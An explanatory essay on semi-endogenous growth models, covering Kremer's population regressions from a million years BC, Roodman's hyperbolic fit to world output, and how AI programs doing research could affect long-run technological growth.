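# Population size and long-run technological growth: semi-endogenous models, their historical tests, and AI researchers

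## How the number of researchers enters a model of growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains long-run technological progress by the number of people looking for new ideas. Its assumptions are that new ideas come from people, that anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and that improvements get harder to find as technology advances. If so, technology can keep advancing at a steady rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing. Economists developed the theory mainly to explain why incomes in rich countries rose so steadily in the twentieth century. They have since applied it to prehistory, falling birth rates and artificial intelligence.

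The last of these applications raises the question of whether a million AI researchers would do for technology what a million more people would. An idea works equally well whoever had it, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others for as long as people must do them. Answering the question requires a model that connects researchers, ideas and income. The standard model consists of two equations and an accounting of who does what.

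### Ideas that everyone can use

Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhea, partly because their parents would withhold fluids. Oral rehydration therapy saves such children with a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, uses the therapy to show how ideas differ from physical goods. A packet of the salts is a rival good because once one child has drunk it, the next child needs another. The recipe is nonrival because any number of parents can follow it on the same day without leaving less of it for others.

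Income per person depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, however many people share them. A new computer makes one worker more productive, so a country needs a million computers to help a million workers. A new recipe helps everyone who learns it, and each person can still use all of it if the population doubles.

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what follows for production with the example of a disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory where 100 workers make 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and the firm pays for no new design. Suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering, to 20,000 hours, and got a 30-megabyte drive for it. Two factories would then turn out three times the original storage. Doubling everything has more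 than doubled the result, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The first equation of the model expresses this:

Y = A^σ L

Y is output, L is the number of people who make goods, and A is the stock of ideas. Economists usually measure A as total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labor and capital do not explain. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas affect output. If σ = 1, a 10% rise in A lets each worker produce 10% more. The equation leaves out machines and buildings, but Jones notes that adding them makes no substantive difference.

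### How economists came to the model

The idea that more people produce more ideas predates formal growth models. In *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960), Simon Kuznets assumed for illustration that 0.05% of any population are geniuses and that larger shares are talented to a lesser degree. If a population grows and trains its children as well as before, it then has proportionately more of each group. Kuznets expected knowledge to grow more than proportionately, because advances in one field help another, as chemistry helps physics, and because creative people do better work around each other. He thought diminishing returns were a remote possibility because the universe is so vast compared with what anyone knows about it. He also called the argument "clearly venturesome", and later theory dropped his optimism about diminishing returns. Julian Simon brought the case for more minds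 to a wide public in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), which argued against the fear of overpopulation.

Kenneth Arrow had meanwhile put a version of this idea into mathematics. *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted as Arrow 1971) starts from the finding that capital per worker cannot account for the rise in incomes, and calls the usual remedy, a time trend, "a confession of ignorance". In Arrow's model, knowledge accumulates as a by-product of investment. Romer (1990), in a second article that year, for the Brookings Institution, credits Arrow with deriving that output per person grows faster when population grows faster. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus reached similar results later in the 1960s. The next generation of growth theorists regarded this dependence on population as something of a defect.

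In Romer's model, firms look for new designs because they can profit from them, and technology grows at a rate proportional to the human capital, or trained ability, used in research. Constant research effort therefore produces constant growth indefinitely, and a large population is "not sufficient" for growth. Jones (1995) objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that such models predict faster growth when research effort increases, but the record of the industrialized countries shows no such acceleration. He changed one term in one equation, which made population growth the source of long-run growth again.

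### The production of ideas

The repaired equation is the second half of the model, the idea production function:

growth of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the stock of ideas, say 1% a year. R is research effort, which for now is the number of researchers. θ is a constant that measures how productive research is in general.

The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how much extra researchers add to progress when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles a year's progress. When λ is below 1, researchers partly repeat one another's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number raises a year's progress by only 41%. If researchers make one another more productive, as Kuznets hoped, λ would be above 1. This is mathematically possible, but economists mostly assume λ is 1 or less.

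The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find as technology, A, rises. Doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research force can achieve if β = 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β = 3. Some economists write φ for 1 − β, so β = 3 is the same as φ = −2.

To close the model, let the population grow at a rate n, and let a fixed share s of it do research while the rest make goods. The long-run growth rate then follows from two rules about growth rates. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. When a quantity carries an exponent, its growth rate multiplies by that exponent, so if A grows at 1% a year, A^3 grows at 3%. (The rules are exact for continuous growth and very close for small annual rates.)

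Start with income per person. Dividing Y = A^σ L by the population gives (1 − s) A^σ. The share s is fixed, so

growth of income per person = σ × growth of A.

Now suppose that A has settled down to a constant growth rate, which economists call balanced growth. The right side of the idea equation, θ R^λ A^(−β), must then be constant too. θ never changes, so the rise in R^λ must exactly cancel the drag from A^(−β). By the second rule,

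λ × growth of R = β × growth of A.

Researchers are a fixed share of the population, so R grows at n, and the growth of A is λn/β. Putting this into the line for income gives the central result:

long-run growth of income per person = λσn/β.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) interprets the fraction λσ/β as the overall degree of increasing returns in the economy. Long-run growth equals this fraction multiplied by the population growth rate, n. If n is zero, long-run growth is also zero. A constant number of researchers still finds new ideas, but each year's ideas add a smaller percentage to what is already known.

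An economy should tend toward this rate. If A grows faster than λn/β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the growing number of researchers can offset, and growth slows. If A grows more slowly than that, the added researchers more than offset the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, derive the same long-run rule in a model with capital and research spending, but find that the economy need not approach this rate smoothly. In their model, knowledge also becomes obsolete. If ideas get hard enough to find, a burst of discovery can leave so few within reach that obsolescence shrinks the stock of useful knowledge, until discovery becomes easy again and the cycle repeats. They present the parameter values that produce the more extreme cycles as a stress test of the theory and do not claim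 that any real economy has them.

A more basic criticism is that the model needs an exponentially growing input to produce steady exponential growth, and it assumes that population is one. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, whatever its causes. He also argues that reproduction is naturally proportional to numbers, as when one cell becomes two and two become four, while there is no comparable reason for knowledge to grow in strict proportion to its existing stock. The second argument seems right that population can grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that people will keep choosing to have enough children for it to do so.

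### Strong and weak scale effects

Setting β = 0 removes the difficulty term, so the growth rate of A is θ R^λ, essentially as in Romer's model. Economists call this case fully endogenous growth and the case of β above 0 semi-endogenous growth. With β = 0, a larger research force permanently raises the growth rate, which is a strong scale effect. With β above 0, it raises the level of technology in the long run but not the long-run growth rate, which is a weak scale effect. A government that permanently raises the share of people in research therefore gets permanently faster growth if β = 0. If β is above 0, it gets a higher level of technology with the same long-run growth rate as before.

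Jones pointed out in 1995 that research effort in rich countries had risen for decades without raising growth rates, which is evidence against β = 0. He also makes a logical objection. If a constant research effort makes knowledge grow exponentially, then with a fixed population, knowledge per person grows just as fast as total knowledge. Income per person would therefore grow even if knowledge were a rival good like machinery, so the theory would not need nonrivalry, which is supposed to be its central idea.

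Several economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, tried to remove the strong scale effect while keeping the long-run effects of policy. In their models, a larger population develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same, and so does growth within each product line. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows that this result requires the number of products to grow in exact proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and the strong scale effect returns. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls, and population growth is again the only lasting source of growth. Even when the proportion is exact, a larger population has a greater variety of goods and is therefore richer. Jones points out that this is still a scale effect, on the level of income, although some of these papers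 have "growth without scale effects" in their titles.

### Two worked examples

Suppose λ = 1, σ = 1, and β = 3, which is roughly what estimates for the American economy imply. If population grows at 1% a year, the stock of ideas grows a third as fast, at about 0.33% a year. Income per person also grows at about 0.33%, because σ = 1. At these rates, population doubles in about 70 years and the stock of ideas in about 210.

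If the number of researchers doubles once and then keeps growing at 1% a year, the growth rate of ideas immediately doubles to 0.67%. But the difficulty term grows with the cube of A. Once A is 26% above its old path, A^3 is twice what it would have been (1.26^3 ≈ 2), which cancels the effect of doubling the researchers and returns growth to 0.33%. In general, doubling R raises the eventual level of technology by a factor of 2^(λ/β).

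The return is slow, with half of the extra growth remaining after about 40 years, according to a formula that Jones derives. It takes longer when β is smaller. In Jones's example, where growth starts at 2% and settles at 1%, the halfway point comes after 14 years at β = 3 and after two centuries at β = 0.2. The table compares the doubling at β = 3 with the same doubling at β = 0 in an economy that also starts at 0.33% growth but has a constant population.

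| Years after researchers double | Gain in technology, β = 3 | Gain in technology, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 40 | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 18% | 40% |
| 500 | 26% | 430% |

The two theories' predictions are practically indistinguishable over a decade but differ greatly after a century. Telling the theories apart requires very long records or cases in which research effort changed by much more than a factor of two.

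A million AI programs that each did the work of one human researcher would add as much to R as a million human researchers. If their number then stayed constant, the gain would be a level effect like the 26%, perhaps a large one, spread over decades. If companies kept adding programs, R would grow faster than the human population, and technology would grow faster too for as long as the additions kept pace. A million more people would add only 10,000 researchers if one person in a hundred does research. But they would also make goods and have children, and in the model the lasting growth of R comes from those children.

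### Which population counts

These models do not imply that a country with fast population growth will have fast income growth, because countries draw on ideas from the rest of the world. Luxembourg and Singapore, as Jones remarks, do not rely only on the inventions of their own few researchers, and population growth in Kenya, Japan or France does not determine income growth there. Kuznets made both points in 1960. He wrote that differences in population growth did little to explain why some countries' incomes grew faster than others', and that knowledge was "transnational in its application", so the returns to a discovery had to be counted wherever people used it.

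The R in the idea equation is therefore the number of researchers among all the people who share ideas. That group includes most of the world today, but before long-distance travel it could be limited to a single continent or island. Patents and trade secrets shrink the group for a while, and people can also lose ideas, as Europeans lost Roman concrete. Because countries share ideas, comparing their growth rates is a poor test of the theory. Better tests follow the world over long periods or compare peoples who had no contact with one another.

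### Why better schooling cannot do the same job

If R counts effective researchers, adjusted for their quality, then improving researchers is as good for growth as adding more of them, but only while their quality keeps rising. American schooling rose from about 4 years per person in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and Jones estimates that this added about half a percentage point a year to growth. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, and a society can make that gain only once. A population growing at 1% a year achieves the same increase in effective researchers in about a century, and can do it again in the next.

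Improving researchers' skills could substitute for adding researchers indefinitely only if the amount people learn per hour rose in proportion to their existing human capital. This is the case in Robert Lucas's 1988 model, where people with twice the human capital add twice as much to it per hour of study. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. It would mean that a child whose parents know twice as much learns twice as much in each hour at school. It would also mean that countries with more schooling grow permanently faster, and that American growth sped up as schooling rose through the twentieth century, but neither happened.

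The underlying reason, according to Romer, is that a skill such as addition belongs to a particular human body. Training a second person to add takes as much work as training the first, each person has only so many years in which to learn, and the skill is lost when that person dies, while a theorem or a blueprint survives. These human limits do not obviously apply to software. Once a developer has trained a program to do some piece of research, a second copy needs only a computer to run on, not more training, and it does not grow old. An argument that the quality of AI researchers has a ceiling would therefore need a basis other than lifespans and the work of teaching.

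## World population from one million BC to 1990

The simplest form of the model takes the population growth rate as given. That suits a rich country today, but for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed. A better plow or crop led to more people, and if more people have more ideas, the next improvement came sooner. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer expressed this loop as an equation and compared it with estimates of world population over a million years. This history is relevant to AI because programs that do research could restart such a loop, with income paying for more programs instead of feeding more people.

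### How ideas and people multiplied each other

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses against the food supply. Economists call an economy Malthusian if better technology gives it more people instead of richer people. To put this into the model, let p be the population and hold the amount of land fixed. Output is then

Y = A p^α

where α lies between 0 and 1 because people crowd the land. With α = 2/3, twice as many people on the same fields produce only 59% more, so each of them gets about 21% less. The remainder, 1 − α, is the land share, which is the part of output that goes to landowners in a competitive economy. Dividing by p gives income per person:

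y = A / p^(1−α).

Now suppose that population grows whenever income is above some level ȳ and shrinks whenever income is below it. This level need not be bare physical survival, since it also depends on how many children people have at a given income. In the simplest version of Kremer's model population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ. Solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

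With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3, so technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

The other half of the loop is the idea production function, with everyone counted as a possible inventor. Kremer starts with the case λ = 1 and β = 0, in which extra people don't duplicate one another's work and ideas don't get harder to find:

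growth of A = θp.

Putting the two halves together gives

growth of p = θp/(1−α).

In Kremer's model, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so a population ten times as large grows at ten times the rate. This prediction distinguishes the model from its rivals. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially, and its growth rate would be unrelated to its size. Animal populations with a limited food supply grow more slowly as they get larger.

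Ronald Lee had built a similar model of accelerating growth in 1988, using Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer objects that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, yet incomes and the speed of technological change both rose over most of history. In his own model, a larger population speeds up technological change without any such pressure.

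Crowding might also reduce invention by leaving people too poor to invent anything. Kremer calculates that, with a land share of one third, an accidental rise in population would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, the feedback loop between population and technology would survive, because population in the loop grows as a result of better technology, so people become more numerous without becoming poorer.

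### Where infinity appears

Write c for θ/(1−α). Since the growth rate of p is its change per year divided by p, the equation becomes

dp/dt = c p².

Dividing both sides by p² puts the speed at which 1/p falls on the left and the constant c on the right. So 1/p falls in a straight line, and a population that starts at p₀ follows

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − c p₀ t).

The denominator reaches zero, and population becomes infinite, after 1/(c p₀) years. This is one divided by the initial growth rate, c p₀. A population that starts out growing at 1% a year therefore becomes infinite after 100 years. It doubles in the first 50 years and is then growing at 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5, with infinitely many doublings before the 100 years are up. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, and the population is finite at every date.

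Accelerating growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that the equation predicts an infinite population at a finite date. This is impossible, so something outside the equation must break the feedback between population and technology before then. It is useful to ask how long the equation described the world before that happened.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted nearly the same curve in 1960. They were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois and had no economic theory behind it. Their reasoning was that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and so act together against nature, which might let a larger population grow faster. They fitted the idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with this result:

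population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

With an exponent of exactly 1, this would be Kremer's equation. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and the engineers called their article in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who meant it tongue in cheek and wanted people to control population growth before finite resources limited it.

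Although the curve was a joke, its predictions were accurate at first. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. After that its error grew quickly, and for 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people.

When the day passed, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which relays United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The acceleration had stopped because birth rates fell as people grew richer, not because of famine or lack of room. The 1960 equation left out that possibility.

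### A million years of estimates

Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which covers 10,000 BC to 1900. He used Edward Deevey's estimates for earlier dates and mainly United Nations figures for later ones. The series starts with *Homo erectus* because that species made tools, so the theory should apply to it.

Kremer uses a regression to fit a straight line relating population growth in each period to population at its start. The line should slope upward through the origin if growth is proportional to population, but be flat and above zero if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population. Over 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year (standard error 0.026). The intercept is −0.002%, indistinguishable from zero.

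With 3.02 billion people in the world in 1960, this coefficient alone implies that population should have been growing at about 1.6% a year and would become infinite 63 years later, in 2023. The table's right-hand column follows the same equation backward and forward from 1960.

| Year | Population in Kremer's data (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Population by the equation (millions) |
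|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 16 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 27 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 63 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 94 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 187 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 365 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 855 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 1,549 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | – | 5,746 |

With one constant and a single starting point, the equation gets within a factor of two of the population a million years earlier, which is impressive for an equation this crude. Its errors in between are large, though. It gives five times the actual population in 5000 BC and not much more than half of it in AD 1. In the data, population grew 34-fold between those dates, while the equation gives less than a fourfold increase. Growth then slowed in the first centuries AD, even though there were more people than ever, and the population stayed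 at 190 million between AD 200 and 400. The number of people is a good guide to growth over tens of thousands of years but a poor one over a few centuries.

Kremer repeated the regression with more weight on long periods, because the periods range from 700,000 years to a single decade and averages over longer ones are less sensitive to temporary shocks. He also ran it on only the years after 200 BC, to check whether the result depended on the prehistoric figures. He also tried other population series by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand, and separate series for Europe, China and India from 200 BC to 1975.

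| Data | Periods | Extra growth per billion people, in percentage points (standard error) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| World since 1,000,000 BC | 37 | 0.52 (0.03) | 92% |
| The same, long periods weighted more | 37 | 0.50 (0.04) | 62% |
| World since 200 BC | 27 | 0.54 (0.03) | 91% |
| The same, long periods weighted more | 27 | 0.55 (0.04) | 79% |
| World since 200 BC, periods of about 200 years | 11 | 1.11 (0.16) | 85% |
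| Deevey | 10 | 0.52 (0.03) | 98% |
| Clark | 18 | 0.50 (0.06) | 82% |
| Durand | 5 | 0.82 (0.06) | 98% |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 (0.32) | 55% |
| China | 22 | 1.21 (0.41) | 30% |
| India | 22 | 4.08 (0.48) | 78% |

The coefficient doubles when the periods are long and equal in length. Under the theory, if population doubles during a period, its growth rate has also doubled by the end, so the average growth rate over the period is well above the rate implied by the starting population.

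The results for Europe, China and India are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. Kremer prefers world data because techniques such as ironmaking had time to spread between regions. If the three regions shared ideas, the growth of each depended partly on their combined population, but the regressions use only local population. Sharing would also help explain why the regional coefficients are higher than the world coefficient, since each region had only a fraction of the people whose ideas it used.

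### Weak spots in the record

Figures for world population in 4000 BC are guesses, and they differ enormously. Deevey gives 86.5 million, while McEvedy and Jones give 7 million. Kremer argues that random errors would have worked against his finding that larger populations grow faster. An estimate that is too low makes growth after that date look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. It would be a worse problem if historians had filled gaps in the data with something like his theory in mind, but he reads McEvedy and Jones as thinking that population jumped after a major invention and then leveled off.

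Kremer also ran the unweighted regression on longer and longer stretches of history to see from what date someone could have detected the pattern. Population becomes statistically significant by 4000 BC but loses significance when the Roman Empire begins to decline in the second century. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, until the Mongol conquests, during which China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million, and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. It loses significance again between 1600 and 1650, with the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. When the regression gives longer periods more weight, population stays significant from 4000 BC onward.

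The Industrial Revolution does not appear to produce the whole result. Average population growth had been rising long before it, from under 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037% in the ten millennia before AD 1, then to 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. In the regional series, population becomes statistically significant by 1600 in India and by 1750 in China, before industry affected either. Kremer does find signs of a break in 1800 if the sample ends in 1960, and of others around 200 BC and after 1960, though these depend on how he weights the periods.

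The hardest objection to answer from these data is that something other than population may have accelerated and driven growth. Kremer concedes that an exponential function of the date, with a suitably chosen constant, can replace population as the explanation. He replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period, and that a second explanation is unnecessary when a simple theory already fits. His argument therefore rests partly on parsimony, because two quantities that both rise ever faster will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

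Kremer can rule out one rival model, in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect (λ = 0 in the idea production function). With a land share of one third, population growth would then be proportional to population only if β were −3, which means that each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold. Kremer finds it implausible that β was −3 until recently and then changed, because one invention would have become less helpful to the next just as systematic science was replacing tinkering. He has separate evidence from landmasses that lost contact with one another after the Ice Age.

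### Did better technology make people richer before 1500?

Kremer's regressions test the whole feedback loop between population and technology, but he assumes its Malthusian half. Ashraf and Galor (2011) test that half separately in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, asking whether places with better technology had larger populations or higher incomes per person.

Their model shows why income should stay constant in the long run. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, so richer parents raise more of them. Population is stable when each adult leaves one surviving child, which happens when income equals the cost of raising a child divided by that share. Technology does not appear in the formula. A new crop raises incomes for a while, but families grow and the land gets crowded until income is back where it was. The Black Death also raised incomes, because it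 left survivors with more land each, but only until the population recovered.

Comparing countries is difficult because population may itself affect technology, as it does in Kremer's model. Ashraf and Galor therefore looked for differences in technology that population did not cause. Regions that took up farming earlier had a technological lead that persisted into the Middle Ages, so the number of years since farming began can serve as a proxy for the level of technology. When a region began farming depended on which domesticable wild plants and animals lived nearby. Ashraf and Galor use the number of these species to isolate the part of the lead that later population did not cause.

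In AD 1, 1000 and 1500, better technology and more productive land were both associated with significantly denser populations, but their effects on income per person were not significantly different from zero. The lack of significance could be due to poor data, since estimates of income in AD 1000 are rough, but the estimated effects on income are also only about a tenth as large as those on density. These small effects would be weaker evidence if the historians who reconstructed the incomes had assumed that people lived near subsistence. The density result does not depend on the income estimates. Ashraf and Galor also look at changes within countries, and find that those whose technology advanced most between 1000 BC and AD 1 gained more people over the next thousand years and had little change in income.

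This supports Kremer's assumption that income stayed roughly constant, though his fuller model lets it rise slowly. In that model, population grows faster only if people are somewhat better off, so income had to rise for population growth to keep pace as technology sped up. Eventually income passed the level above which richer families have fewer children, and faster technological growth no longer raised population growth. While population growth was a small fraction of a percent a year, the rise in income needed to sustain it was probably too small to detect by comparing countries.

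### When population growth accelerates

So far the loop has assumed that ideas do not get harder to find. With the full idea production function, the growth of A is θ p^λ A^(−β). In a Malthusian economy A is proportional to p^(1−α), so A^(−β) is proportional to p^(−(1−α)β). Substituting this, and remembering that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, gives

growth of p = constant × p^(λ − (1−α)β).

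The population growth rate rises over time only if the exponent is positive, which requires λ to exceed the land share times β. If the exponent is zero, population grows exponentially, and if it is negative, the growth rate falls as population increases.

With the American values, λ = 1 and β = 3, each person adds only an eighth as much to growth after technology doubles. If the land share is one third, the doubling also supports eight times as many people, so the two effects cancel exactly and growth does not accelerate. If the land share is 0.1, the doubling supports 2^10, or 1,024, times as many people, so growth becomes 128 times as fast.

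Kremer uses both land shares. He calls one third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had work outside farming. The estimate of 0.1 comes from an example that counts tools, animals and buildings separately from land. These can grow with the population, so they don't limit it as land does. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, observed that the choice of estimate determines the prediction.

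Kremer also estimated the exponent, getting values between 0.91 and 1.43 depending on the weights and on whether the sample stops in 1960. He warns that the data do not determine the exponent precisely. All the estimates are far above zero, the value that λ = 1, β = 3 and a land share of one third imply. They are also above 0.7, the value if the land share is 0.1 instead, but the lowest estimate exceeds it by only about two standard errors.

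Population figures alone cannot separate λ from β, since many pairs give the same exponent. At Robert Lucas's suggestion, Kremer combined an exponent of 1 with the semi-endogenous model's modern growth rule, in which technology grows at λn/β. If technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, λ must be twice β. With a land share of one third, this gives λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which is far below 3. The calculation assumes that research effort grows only as fast as population, but the number of researchers in rich countries grew faster than that in the twentieth century. If research effort grows faster but technological progress stays the same, the implied β is higher.

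If β was 3 throughout history, an exponent of 1 requires λ = 1.3 with the low land share and λ = 2 with the high one. People would then have had to make one another considerably more inventive, as Kuznets suggested. A simpler explanation may be that ideas were easier to find when fewer had been found, in which case we can infer little about the Bronze Age from a β measured in twentieth-century America.

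## World output since 10,000 BC: steady acceleration or a few jumps

Population was a fair measure of technology while better technology mostly produced more people. Since about 1800, better technology has also made people much richer, so a test of accelerating growth that includes modern times needs a measure of output. The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took millennia.

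Researchers agree that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age but disagree about how it sped up. David Roodman, who studied the question for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fits a single accelerating process to the whole record. The economist Robin Hanson describes long periods of constant growth rates separated by jumps. Ben Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-time transition, with no accelerating trend before it. If the size of the economy has always driven its growth rate, AI researchers would strengthen a very old mechanism, and history is a better guide to their effects than if growth changed only a few times, for reasons particular to each change.

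### Estimating output without records

Economists estimate ancient GWP by multiplying a guess at the number of people by a guess at their average income. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) does this for a million years, using Kremer's population figures and, for the years since 1820, incomes that the economic historian Angus Maddison reconstructed. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth.

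He also made a large adjustment for new goods. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by four. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. In 1990 dollars, his estimate of world output in AD 1 is $18.5 billion with the adjustment and $68.7 billion without it.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that De Long's relationship comes from the period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down, so it may not apply to the millennia before. His series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 10,000 BC. From AD 1 he uses Maddison's incomes, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and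 1400, though survivors of the Black Death in Europe probably became richer.

Because estimated incomes changed little before 1500, nearly all the early growth in these series comes from the population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, De Long's and Maddison's. Both rely heavily on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones that Kremer used.

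In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021) concludes that most of McEvedy and Jones's population figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet they give populations back to 400 BC. They assign the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. They defend their world total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.

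Kremer had hoped that the historians did not fill gaps with a theory of growth in mind, but this passage shows that they sometimes did. That doesn't mean they created the acceleration. Guinnane reads them as believing that growth was constant until the late Middle Ages, and filling gaps on that assumption would hide any acceleration before then and exaggerate the break afterward.

### One process with random shocks

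Leaving out some technical detail, Roodman's model is

growth of Y = kY^B − d + random shocks

Y is GWP, k sets the overall pace, and d is the slow rate at which societies lose what they build and know. The exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. At B = 0 growth is exponential, and at B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, as Kremer found for population. At B = 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. Without shocks or decay, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × current growth rate) years.

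Roodman's main technical contribution is the way he models shocks. Kremer's regressions do not account for how an event early in a long period affects growth in the rest of it. In Roodman's model, shocks arrive continuously and their effects build up, because an epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to model interest rates and option prices.

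Fitted to gross world product since 10,000 BC, the model gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47% and takes about two thirds as long as the one before. In simulations starting from 2019 output, half of the futures have infinite output by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

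| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures lowered by their margin of error | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised by their margin of error | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP since 1,000,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1,000,000 BC, one figure per year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

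The margins of error are large, at 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for AD 1, but raising or lowering all the early figures together hardly changes the result. However, this keeps the general shape of the data the same, so it does not test what would happen if the figure for AD 1 were too low and the one for 1500 about right.

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BC, and actual gross world product stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But the simulated histories vary widely. In a smaller set of twenty, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because a model that allows such different histories is hard to contradict with the single history we have.

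The model does worse at prediction. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even when Roodman adds the earlier industrial growth to the data. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts. Independent shocks should not produce a run of high results followed by a run of low ones. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth seems to have broken with the past.

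The recent shortfall also affects the date of 2047. For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019 at B = 0.55, it would already have to be growing at about 6.5% a year, but its doubling between 2000 and 2019 corresponds to less than 4% a year. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, and actual growth has been much slower than that calculation predicts. With the actual growth rate, the formula without shocks gives a date of about 2069.

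In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will matter, such as the time it takes to adopt an invention or limits on energy, rather than as a forecast. When he adds natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom ends in collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might surge, most plausibly because of AI, or shrink, though he cautions that the future need not follow past patterns.

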